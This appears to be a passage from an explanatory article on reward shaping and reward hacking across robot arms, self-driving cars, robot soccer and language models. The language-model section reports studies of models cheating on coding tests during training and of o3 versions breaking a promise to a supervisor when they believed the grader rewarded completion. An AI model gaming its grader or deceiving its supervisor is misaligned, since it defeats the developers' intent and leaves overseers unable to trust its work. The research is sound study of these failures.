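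Intermediate rewards are clearly useful for robot arms, because real trials are slow. *DenseReward* (2026) reports that they helped a real arm improve at stacking cups after about 20 attempts and at putting a ball in a basket after about 10. But a soccer simulator can calculate the distance from the ball to the goal exactly, while these systems usually have to estimate progress from images. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn that such estimates can stay high after a wrong move, so they reward a movement for resembling the change that a successful attempt would produce. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to add a detector for unfamiliar situations and a separate check on grasping to keep policies from exploiting the reward. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses potential-based shaping for the same purpose.

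Cars trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to stand still, like the humanoid, for two different reasons. *DriveMind* (2025) describes rewards made up only of penalties, under which the best policy is often not to move, so more training cannot fix the problem. In *CaRL* (2025), a car trained with a detailed shaped reward also failed to drive on many routes, but moving would have earned it more reward. It collected the easier rewards for position and direction but not the reward for speed. As with the OP3, training had failed to find a better policy. *CaRL* recommends a simpler reward with a finite total, so that a policy cannot collect it forever.

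### Language models and their graders

Intermediate rewards seem to matter less for reward hacking in at least one kind of language-model training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared rewarding a model for the share of coding tests it passed with rewarding it only for passing them all. Cheating began slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and cheating ended up about equally common under both rewards. Both depend on the same tests, so partial credit does not remove the opportunity to cheat.

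A language model may also form beliefs about the *grader*, the process that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

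| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Comparing returns, as in Ng's test, cannot detect this, because a model that wants to please its grader earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader is right. Soccer policies have shown nothing comparable, and the player that stands by the ball collecting bonuses can do so without any concept of reward.

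In robot soccer, varying the floor, the ball and the opponents during training makes a policy more reliable. In language models, more varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* puts forward using a simple mathematical model. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, unlike a trick specific to one task.

### Tasks without an agreed score

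Both sides in a soccer match accept the score, so a designer can always check a shaped reward against goals. Booth and colleagues could identify invalid rewards because their game also had a known measure of success. Driving has no such measure. Knox and colleagues list progress, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience as factors, and the people affected would weigh these differently.

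Official statistics can conflict. California requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel between disengagements, which occur when a safety driver takes over or the system switches off. If cautious safety drivers take over sooner, that distance falls, which makes the cars look worse even though the distance between collisions may rise.

People also find it harder to agree on how a robot should move than on whether it succeeded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.83 for completing the task but only 0.54 for doing it naturally. Soccer avoids this disagreement only when goals are all that counts, so a designer who also wants attractive passing or a human-looking run has to decide whose judgement to use.

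The ranking test still works without an agreed score if the designer chooses extreme cases. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one, whatever they think about speed or comfort. But the designer cannot use the test to decide how many minutes of delay a smoother ride is worth.
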